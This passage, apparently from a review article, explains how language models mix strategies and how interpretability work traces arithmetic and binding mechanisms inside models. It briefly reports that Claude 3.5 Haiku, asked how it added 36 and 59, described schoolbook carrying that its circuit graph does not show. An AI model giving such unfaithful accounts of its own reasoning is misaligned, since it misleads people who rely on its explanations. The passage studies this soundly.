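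Even the remaining gap might not come from a blend. The task allows both quantities to have the same unit, and then the larger number is always correct. Suppose a model strongly prefers the correct answer whenever the units match, but is undecided when the units differ and the quantities are close. A surrogate that gives the two signs equal weight would fit this model perfectly near the boundary, because the signs cancel there whenever the units differ. Yet the model would be comparing numbers directly on some questions and failing to convert units on others, without adding up any cues. Scoring questions with matching units separately from those with differing units would help distinguish the two explanations.

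The signs also predicted much less when the researchers mixed metric and imperial lengths. Near the boundary, the signs had an R² of −0.06, and a finer set of cues, which recorded roughly how large each difference was, reached only 0.30. One likely reason is that the sign of the unit difference is the same for a yard and a metre as for a millimetre and a kilometre, even though a yard is 0.91 m. Matching units are also rarer in this set, making up 8 of the 64 possible ordered pairs instead of 4 of 16.

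The researchers supported the surrogate results with interchange interventions. They trained a program to find one part of the network's activity that carried the number difference and another that carried the unit difference, then replaced both with activity from other questions. The answer changed as predicted in 89% of cases, averaged over three layers, compared with 81% for parts meant to carry the two quantities on a common scale. Chance was 50%, and the rate fell to about that level when the researchers swapped the two replacements or used randomly chosen parts.

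These interventions suggest that the network compares numbers and units separately, but they do not show that it relies on heuristics. The researchers predicted the new answer by adding the two differences in full, and that sum is the quantity margin. A network could therefore pass the test by running an exact algorithm that never converts anything to a common unit. The evidence for rough cues over exact ones comes from the surrogates. The researchers say that their methods don't rule out exact computation, and that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one model.

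The results also apply only to immediate answers. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm. On an easier question, it converted one length and then just wrote that the other was tiny.

### When a model follows a different rule

Surrogates are useful for blends because they add up cues. If a model may be following one rule instead of another, an evaluator can score its answers under each rule, as Siegler did with children. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, did this with the n-back task, a memory test in which the respondent receives letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. An earlier study had concluded from GPT-3.5's poor scores on 2-back and 3-back that the model had a limited working memory, much like a person's.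 Hu and Lewis suspected that some models were doing a different task.

Hu and Lewis had the models name the earlier letter as well as answer "identical" or "different", because those answers alone would not have clearly shown which rule a model was following. Each sequence had 24 letters and 8 matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right two thirds of the time. If the sequence begins r, f, m, then m is "different" under both the 1-back and the 2-back rule, but a model following the 1-back rule names f and one following the 2-back rule names r.

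On the 2-back task, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time, Gemma 2 27B 57% and Qwen 1.5 14B 9%. Nearly all of Qwen's answers fitted the 1-back rule throughout the sequence, even though the prompt contained 2-back instructions and a complete worked example. It did the 1-back task perfectly when asked to. Someone who scored it only under the 2-back rule might have concluded that it had a poor memory. These models are long out of date, but evaluators may still find that a model with a low score under one rule has a high score under another.

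Gemma mixed the two rules. Early in a sequence its answers mostly followed the 2-back rule, and from about halfway they more often followed the 1-back rule. Hu and Lewis tested whether its own earlier answers were responsible by replacing them with answers that followed the 1-back rule. The more of these they inserted, the more often Gemma followed the 1-back rule afterwards, so earlier 1-back answers in the conversation helped to maintain the wrong rule. Correct 2-back answers did not have as strong an effect. Hu and Lewis averaged over 50 sequences at each step, so the gradual drift could consist of abrupt switches at different points in different sequences, just as group averages can hide abrupt changes in children.

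Newer models also follow the wrong rule when a question looks familiar. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the literal explanation works. The altered riddles are diagnostic items, because a model that looks for a trick and one that reads the question literally will give different explanations.

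Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question ten times with extended reasoning turned off. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. In about 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it had a trick when it had none.

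A lower score alone could mean that the altered versions were harder. The kind of error is better evidence of a specific strategy. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle to see whether it could complete the text from memory. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. We would expect this if models partly retrieve stored solutions, whereas a general weakness at word problems would lower both scores.

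The models looked for a trick in about 83% of answers to real riddles, compared with 50% of answers to altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the altered riddles literally. The 50% figure does not show whether a model's choice varied between riddles or between repetitions of the same riddle.

A model's strategy can also depend on the size of the problem. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), models given few candidate variables mostly checked the possible pairs one by one. With more candidates, they shifted to eliminating candidates by going through the evidence one trial at a time. Another language model classified the written responses, so this result depends on what the models wrote as well as their final answers.

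### Splitting a score into reasoning, memorisation and guessing

In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can also move the correct option without changing the question. Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the 198 difficult questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. The model answered without written reasoning and got about 43% right when the correct option was always A, and about 24% when it was always D.

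Radha and Goktas explained such differences with a mixture of three strategies. On a given question the model reasons with probability *R*, memorises with probability *M* and guesses with probability *G*. Reasoning always succeeds, and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. "Memorising" has an unusual meaning here. It always succeeds if the correct option is in the model's favoured position, and otherwise it succeeds a quarter of the time. Let A_f be the accuracy when the correct option is in the favoured position and A_o the accuracy when it is elsewhere. Then

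A_f = M + R + G/4

A_o = M/4 + R + G/4

M + R + G = 1.

Solving these equations gives

M = (A_f − A_o) / 0.75

R = (A_o − 0.25) / 0.75

G = (1 − A_f) / 0.75.

In an example from Radha and Goktas, a model gets 80% right in the favoured position and 45% elsewhere. These scores imply a mix of 47% memorisation and about 27% each of reasoning and guessing.

Each question has two observed accuracies and two free parameters, since the third share follows from the other two. The equations can therefore reproduce almost any pair of accuracies exactly, whatever the model is doing. Radha and Goktas took the close agreement between predicted and observed accuracies as support for the mixture. But they had calculated the shares from those same observed accuracies, so the agreement is no evidence for the three strategies.

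The few misfits are also close to what the algebra would produce. If the favoured position has the highest accuracy, only the share *R* can be negative, and it is negative when A_o is below 25%. The average accuracy over the four positions is then at most (1 + 3 × 0.25) / 4, or 44%. Radha and Goktas report near-perfect agreement for questions above 40% accuracy and deviations below. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between reasoning and accuracy, but *R* is A_o on a different scale, and A_o has three quarters of the weight in the average accuracy.

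Choosing the favoured position after seeing the results would also make memorisation appear where there is none. Suppose a model has no preference for any position and gets a question right half the time in all four. With 100 trials per position, the best position would beat the average of the others by about 7 percentage points by chance, which would come out as 9% memorisation in the equations. Radha and Goktas inferred that memorisation always contributes because they found no questions that involved only reasoning and guessing, but random variation could produce the same pattern.

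The shares also depend heavily on the assumptions. A model that always chooses option A would score 100% when A is correct and 0% otherwise. The equations would then give 133% memorisation and −33% reasoning, because they assume that a memorising model still guesses correctly a quarter of the time when the answer is elsewhere. The table shows the shares for the example of 80% and 45% under other assumptions.

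| Assumption | Memorisation | Reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| A memorising model always chooses its favoured position | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| As in the original, but reasoning is right only 62.5% of the time | 47% | 53% | 0% |

All three rows fit the two accuracies exactly. If the success rate of reasoning is unknown, there are three free parameters but only two observations, so the share of reasoning in the original model could be anywhere between 27% and 53%.

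A blend fits as well. Suppose every option's logit starts at zero, and the model always adds 1.40 to the correct option and 1.08 to the option in the favoured position. The softmax function then gives the correct option a probability of 80% when it is in the favoured position and 45% when it is elsewhere. This model does the same thing on every trial, so it makes no sense to ask on what share of trials it reasons.

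A model can also be insensitive to position without reasoning. If it has memorised the text of the correct answer, it will choose that answer wherever it appears and score 100% for reasoning under the equations. A model that always picks the longest option will get the same score on questions where the longest option is correct. If a model can rule out two of the four options and then picks at random between the others, its accuracy is 50% in every position. Under the equations, this is equivalent to reasoning a third of the time and guessing blindly the rest, although the model never does either. "Position-independent success, corrected for guessing" would be a more accurate name for *R*.

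The experiment shows that the order of the options affected GPT-4o-mini's answers. Evaluators could learn more from the same data by also looking at which wrong options the model chose. With four positions for the correct option and four possible choices, each question provides 12 independent proportions instead of two accuracies. A mixture with two or three parameters could easily fail to fit these, so a good fit would be informative.

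Researchers could also test predictions on new data. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fitted a model of choice, with parameters for memory and bias, to the choices of people and language models. In all 38 comparisons, this model predicted choices outside the fitted data better than each respondent's own choice frequencies did. The prediction could have failed, unlike a fit with as many parameters as observations.

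### Right once and right every time

Evaluators can also look for mixtures by asking a question repeatedly and in several versions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Those in a family share an underlying task but differ in names, wording or visual details, and their correct answers may differ too.

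Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If it was right *c* times, its single-try accuracy on that question is c/6, and the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 items from *c*. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. To score a family, Kelly and colleagues multiplied this chance over its four questions. The result is the probability that all 16 answers are right.

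The five best models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, had single-try accuracies between 96% and 98%. Their family scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable, since a family counts as solved only if all 16 answers are right. The five models were right on 96.9% of single tries on average. If every error were an independent slip, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 60% of families. If each model always failed the same questions and always solved the others, and failures were unrelated between the versions of a task, the figure would be about 88%, close to the observed 86%. The best models therefore mostly repeat their errors when asked the same question again, but often avoid them when the question changes slightly.

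Other results support this pattern. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. Failing one version only weakly predicted failing another. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

The results could mean that a model solves one version with a sound method and another with a heuristic that fails, but they also fit a single method that works better on some inputs. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A model might count objects the same way in every picture and miss one only where two overlap. It would then fail the same picture repeatedly and succeed on the other three without changing strategy. Consistent with this, 173 of 303 counting errors were off by one or had a single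 wrong element.

Variation between repeats of the same question is also ambiguous, since switching between strategies, slips and blends can all produce it. In 42 of 132 errors on simple text procedures, most of them by small models, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer, which looks more like a slip than a second strategy.

Errors shared by many models can point to a difficult question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together received only 11 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that all four versions required the same logic, but that doesn't make them equally hard for a model. These models might share a heuristic that fails on that version, or they might use a single method that is harder to apply to it.

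Some errors suggest a specific second strategy, which is retrieving familiar answers. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the detail the researchers had changed. Retrieval predicts these mistakes, much as it does for the altered riddles. An off-by-one error is not comparable evidence of retrieval.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the inconsistency rates should not be applied to ordinary use. This selection probably makes inconsistency look more common than it is on everyday questions of similar difficulty. Most of the 18 models came out after question collection ended, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

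A model can also mix strategies and still get every answer right. For example, it might use an exact method on two versions of a task and a heuristic on the other two, where the heuristic happens to give correct answers. Repeating the same items would not reveal the heuristic, but diagnostic items, on which the two methods give different answers, could.

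## Does a language model do arithmetic with one algorithm or many heuristics?

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right when neither number is above 300. It makes few errors and shows no working, so its answers are little help in determining how it adds. It might add digit by digit, recall the sum, or combine partial cues. Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked for the strategy inside the network. They studied Llama3-8B most closely and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

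### Finding the neurons that matter

The search began with activation patching, a form of interchange intervention. The researchers ran the network on one prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of a single attention head or MLP layer, at one token position, with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured the effect as

E = ½ · [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ],

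where *r* is the right answer (158), *r′* is the answer to the other prompt (38), and the star marks probabilities after the replacement. If the probability of 158 falls from 90% to 60% and that of 38 rises from 1% to 2%, the effect is ½ · (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. They averaged over 100 prompts for each of the four operations, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds numerical properties to the vector of each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the "=" sign, which is the last position. One head copies the first number, another the operation and a third the second number. From about halfway through the 32 layers, the MLPs at the last position produce the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer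 from the network's activity, succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 on.

To test whether these components were sufficient, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity across arithmetic prompts. They divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit, then rescaled this ratio so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96. This measure of faithfulness is more lenient than accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, even though the model would answer wrongly at temperature zero.

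The researchers patched single neurons in the same way and found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough for a high score. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately.

### Sorting neurons into heuristics

When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers looked at which numbers activate each neuron and which answers its vector promotes. They defined several types of heuristic:

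- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** the two numbers are equal.
- **Multiple results:** the neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers (division only).

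A program then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. If a heuristic applied to *k* prompts, the program took the *k* prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fit the heuristic. For heuristics about the result, it also factored in how much the neuron promoted the right answer. A neuron was labelled with a heuristic if the overlap was at least 60%, and it could have several labels. The program labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation.

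That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because broad heuristics reach the 60% threshold much more easily than narrow ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that heuristic on about 50% of prompts. For a number ending in 5, the overlap expected by chance is only 10%, so a score of 60% is much stronger evidence.

### One sum through four neurons

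Nikankin and colleagues give four randomly chosen addition neurons as examples. If each neuron behaves as its labels describe, all four should be active on 37 + 227 = 264.

| Neuron | Labels that fit 37 + 227 | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, no. 10226 | first number between 0 and 50 | no clear pattern |
| Layer 17, no. 1463 | each number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | mostly numbers ending in 2 |
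| Layer 31, no. 9208 | result between 240 and 270 | 250 to 259 |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | result ends in 64 | numbers ending in 63 or 64 |

None of these neurons singles out 264, and the third gives more support to every number from 250 to 259. The two earlier neurons work indirectly. If two numbers each leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, their sum leaves remainder 4 and so ends in 4 or 9. The layer 17 neuron does not promote such numbers, so later layers have to use what it detects.

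A simplified calculation shows how such cues can still produce the right answer. Suppose one heuristic supports results from 240 to 270, another supports results ending in 64, and a third supports results that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, the heuristics support 31, 10 and 200 numbers respectively, and all three support only 264. If every logit starts at zero and each heuristic adds 3 to the logits of the numbers it supports, the softmax function gives 264 a probability of 43%. If each adds 5, the probability is 91%.

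The right heuristics can therefore be active and still give the right answer too little support. The researchers found roughly this when they compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

### Removing one heuristic at a time

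If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mostly reduce accuracy on prompts where that heuristic applies. The researchers tested this by setting all neurons with a given label to zero. Accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. A partial drop makes sense if the model combines several heuristics, because the remaining ones still support the right answer.

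In a second experiment, they used each prompt's numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. The model's accuracy fell much further than when they removed equally many neurons whose heuristics did not apply. The neurons' heuristic labels can therefore be used to predict which sums the model will get wrong when particular neurons are removed.

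These experiments are good evidence that the labels capture something real, but they do not show that the model has no algorithm. Someone who does column addition relies on memorised single-digit sums. If they forgot 6 + 9, they would fail on exactly the problems that need it, even though they were following one algorithm. A network that carried out an algorithm with specialised neurons would also fail only on certain problems if some of those neurons were disabled.

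The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that remained in the final set already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. However, step 23,000 was the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic performance, and a different mechanism could have come before it. Pythia is also poor at arithmetic. The finished model gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and it scores 75% on division in large part because half the answers are 0.

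### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, using a method from *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs built from more interpretable units, called features. They then graphed how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths, which together give 95. The first estimates the size of the sum. Its features for adding something near 57 and for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The second path determines the last digit, because a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

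Two imprecise paths can combine into an exact method. Suppose one path estimates a sum as 92 and the other finds that its last digit is 5. The closest numbers ending in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. If the last digit is correct and the estimate is off by less than 5, the sum must be 95, and the same reasoning works for any sum. Whether a model that combines paths this way has an exact method or a heuristic that fails on some inputs therefore depends on whether its estimate is always close enough.

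The last-digit feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. When Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to add 36 to 1959. The researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described a different method, in which it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph contains the single-digit sum but shows no carrying. A likely explanation is that the model learned to explain addition from texts that describe the schoolbook method, while training shaped its actual computation separately. The graph made it possible to check Claude's explanation, just as solution times let Siegler check children's reports.

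The check isn't conclusive because the method, as Anthropic acknowledges, reveals only part of what happens inside the model. The model could have a carrying step that the graph leaves out. The evidence that the model runs an estimate alongside a last-digit path is stronger than the evidence that nothing else contributes.

### Addition as rotation

A third account of the same task is geometric. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models, including GPT-J, and found that they represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° · n / T. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit and the one with period 100 encodes the last two.

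To add two numbers, the network can add their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. Networks can carry it out with multiplications and additions, because

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β,

and a similar formula holds for the sine. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of the digit 5. On the circle with period 100 the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

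The small circle is useful because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on it. They are only 3.6° apart on the large circle, so a small error there would change the answer. A noisy network therefore does best to take the approximate size from the large circle and the last digit from the small one, which closely resembles the two paths in Claude.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and that layers 19 to 27, along with a few attention heads, turn it into logits. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters described the activity at the last position better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They took the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm, since computing that helix is its central step. But a large set of neurons that had each memorised a few combinations could also produce a point on the right helix,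 so the helix alone does not show how the network computed the sum.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models use no robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described a specific one. Both groups studied GPT-J, and their findings about where the computation happens agree well. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from the model's last token position starting at layer 17, which is about where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model builds the helix representing the sum.

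The same neuron can even fit both descriptions. Imagine a neuron whose activity is

cos(2π(a − 2) / 5) + cos(2π(b − 2) / 5),

where *a* and *b* are the two numbers. It responds smoothly to their positions on the circle with period 5, and is most active when both leave remainder 2. Of the fifth of prompts that activate it most, about 60% have a first number with remainder 2, and the same goes for the second number. It therefore sits right at the threshold for the two labels that the program gave to neuron 1463 in layer 17. A labelling method that looks only at the strongest activations can turn part of a rotation into two separate heuristics.

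*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fit this picture. They belong to a module in layer 18 that adds numbers separately on each circle, and they fall into groups according to the circle they work on. For 6 + 8, the module gets remainder 0 on the circle with period 2 and remainder 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. The model also uses this module for dates. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts the result to February. The researchers could change the predicted month by moving the module's output along all the circles at once, but only after making the circles many times larger than normal. They call their account incomplete.

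Many neurons in the bag of heuristics may also act after the main calculation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same labelling program to Llama3-8B. For addition in ordinary symbols, about 79% of the assigned labels concern the result, such as its last digits or remainder, and the rest concern the two numbers being added. Finding a neuron that responds when the result ends in 64 does not explain how the network worked out those digits. The neuron may just read them from the helix and promote matching answers.

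The three accounts of addition probably describe similar computations at different levels. Single neurons respond to ranges and remainders, each group of neurons adds on one circle, and the circles together specify the sum. Nobody has yet shown this in one model with all three methods, and we don't know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a helix.

The accounts differ on how much the rotation explains. Nikankin and colleagues consider such circular features only part of a more complex mechanism, and a rotation does not obviously explain heuristics such as "the two numbers are equal". The helix also has a clearer causal role in addition and subtraction than in multiplication and division. Even when the mechanism is described as an exact algorithm, the model makes errors. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, GPT-J gets 80.5% of two-digit additions right. On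 Nikankin and colleagues' additions, with numbers up to 300, it gets 23% right.

Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that number representations with this periodic structure are universal across language models, but that only some of them separate the remainders in a way a linear probe can read. Whether they do depends on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). When a model is trained only on addition and each number is a single token, several strategies can solve the problems, and the representations it learns vary with the optimizer. Finding circles in a model is therefore not enough to conclude that it adds by rotation.

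### Is the neuron the right unit?

Calling each neuron a heuristic makes sense only if each neuron has a fairly specific function. For years, many researchers doubted that neurons did, because single neurons often responded to unrelated inputs. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

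In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Much of the apparent disorder comes from neurons that grow to cover neighbouring cases. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure because it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

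The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some had unrelated roles. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a single answer would therefore have more neurons to examine in the larger model, even if each had a clear meaning.

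*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, distinguishes what activates a neuron from what the neuron contributes. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs are unrelated, but for both the neuron promotes "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

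These findings support labeling neurons individually, but a unit with a clear meaning isn't necessarily a separate strategy. If we count anything an intervention can change separately as one part of a blend, Llama3-8B has thousands of parts for addition when we count neurons, but only a handful when we count circles. Neurons are better for predicting which sums will fail after a small deletion, while circles explain more simply why the same neurons help with both sums and months.

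### Word problems, code and newer models

Researchers first found the bag of heuristics in bare sums such as "226 − 68 =". Naganna and colleagues asked whether models use different neurons when the same calculation appears in Python code or a word problem, which would mean that models switch between strategies as well as blend them. The format does affect accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B solves 21% of multiplications written in symbols, 48% in word problems and 73% in code.

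Naganna and colleagues found the important neurons for each format and kept those that all three formats shared. For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that the failures come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

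The experiment is better evidence for a shared final stage than for a shared calculation. The copied neurons lie in layers 16 and above, at the last position, where a linear probe can read the answer from layer 19 onward, so copying their activity may transfer an answer that the network has already worked out. The correction would work just as well if code and symbols led to the same output neurons through different earlier mechanisms. The neurons' heuristic labels also changed with the format more than one would expect from a single fixed mechanism. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and only 20% to 25% did for the other operations.

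Several of these studies date from 2026, but the models whose arithmetic they trace are older. GPT-J came out in 2021, Pythia in 2023, and the Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024. The 2026 work on neurons in newer and larger models is mostly about text and does not show how those models add. Researchers chose Llama 3 partly because its single-token numbers make individual neurons easier to study. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might add differently, since the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

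## How can interventions separate mechanisms that act at the same time?

When several mechanisms support the same answer, the answer doesn't show how many there are. Deleting one mechanism may not show this either, because the others can still produce the answer. An interchange intervention can distinguish them if researchers choose the two inputs so that each mechanism leads to a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, applied this idea to binding, which means keeping track of which things in a text belong together.

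### Three ways to find what Tim loves

Suppose a model reads four statements about who loves what and then has to say what Tim loves. It could find the answer in three ways:

- The positional mechanism uses the place of Tim's statement in the list. Tim comes fourth, so the answer is the fourth food.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question. The answer is the food bound to "Tim", wherever it appears.
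- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, "tea", which the network obtained in an earlier step.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", there is no label on "Tim" that the word "tea" could match. But the vector at "tea" comes later, so it can store a pointer to "Tim". The "tea" in the question picks up this pointer, and the last token of the prompt follows it back to "Tim".

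On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the right answer. To make the mechanisms give different answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each original prompt with a second prompt, called the donor here, which supplies the replacement activity.

| | Original | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Statement 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Statement 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
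| Statement 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

They saved the donor's residual stream vector at the last token, at a layer where it already holds the information needed to find the answer but not yet the answer itself, and inserted it into the original run. What the model says next depends on which information it uses:

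- If the vector says "second statement", the model answers jam, the second food in the original.
- If it says "Ann", the model answers ale, because Ann loves ale in the original.
- If it holds a pointer to "pie", the model finds that word in the original and answers pie.
- If the replacement has no effect, the answer is still tea.

### Pairs of inputs that hide the mixture

With a poorly chosen donor, this experiment could not separate the mechanisms. Suppose the donor had the same four statements as the original and differed only in asking about Joe. The second statement, the name Joe and a pointer to "jam" would all lead to jam. The replacement would change the answer from tea to jam every time, and a researcher testing only the positional mechanism would record a perfect result.

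Reordering the statements separates only some of the mechanisms. If the donor begins with "Joe loves jam, Ann loves ale" and asks about Ann, position leads to jam, but the name and the pointer both lead to ale. To separate those two, the donor also has to pair the names with different foods. Like diagnostic items in a behavioural test, good donors make each mechanism predict a different answer. The list also needs at least four statements to contain enough foods for three predictions that differ from each other and from the original answer. Some of the earlier studies that found only a positional mechanism used lists of two or three.

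Even with the pair in the table, an answer of pie after the replacement is ambiguous, because pie is also the donor's own answer. The saved vector may have contained a pointer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor so that its answer did not occur in the original. In their example donor, Ann loves cod. A vector that contains the answer should make the model answer cod, while a pointer to "cod" has no target in a text without that word.

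At the last layer before the answer appears, the replacement made the model give the donor's answer when the original text contained it, but not when the text lacked it. The failure would not be surprising at this layer if the replacement had not worked when the text contained the answer. One layer later, the same replacement produced the answer even when the text lacked it, so the model has no general block on answers that are absent from the text. As a further check, the researchers prevented the last token from taking information from the word the pointer referred to. This stopped the model from giving that word at the earlier layer but not at the later one.

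### Position at the ends, names and pointers in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two binding tasks. They tested only two of the models on all ten of their tasks. In the main experiments, each prompt had 20 groups of two or three items, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument.

When the saved vector pointed to the first or last group, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Among the rest, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the question asked for the first item in a group, as the word order would suggest. The lexical mechanism dominated when the question asked for the last item, and the model used both the reflexive and lexical mechanisms for a middle item.

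The 20% figure understates the influence of position. Many answers matched none of the three predictions exactly, but most of these came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted. If that mechanism predicted group 10, for example, the model might answer from group 9 or 11. The network seems to represent middle positions only roughly. A linear probe could read the first and last positions from its activity, but the activity for neighbouring middle positions overlapped.

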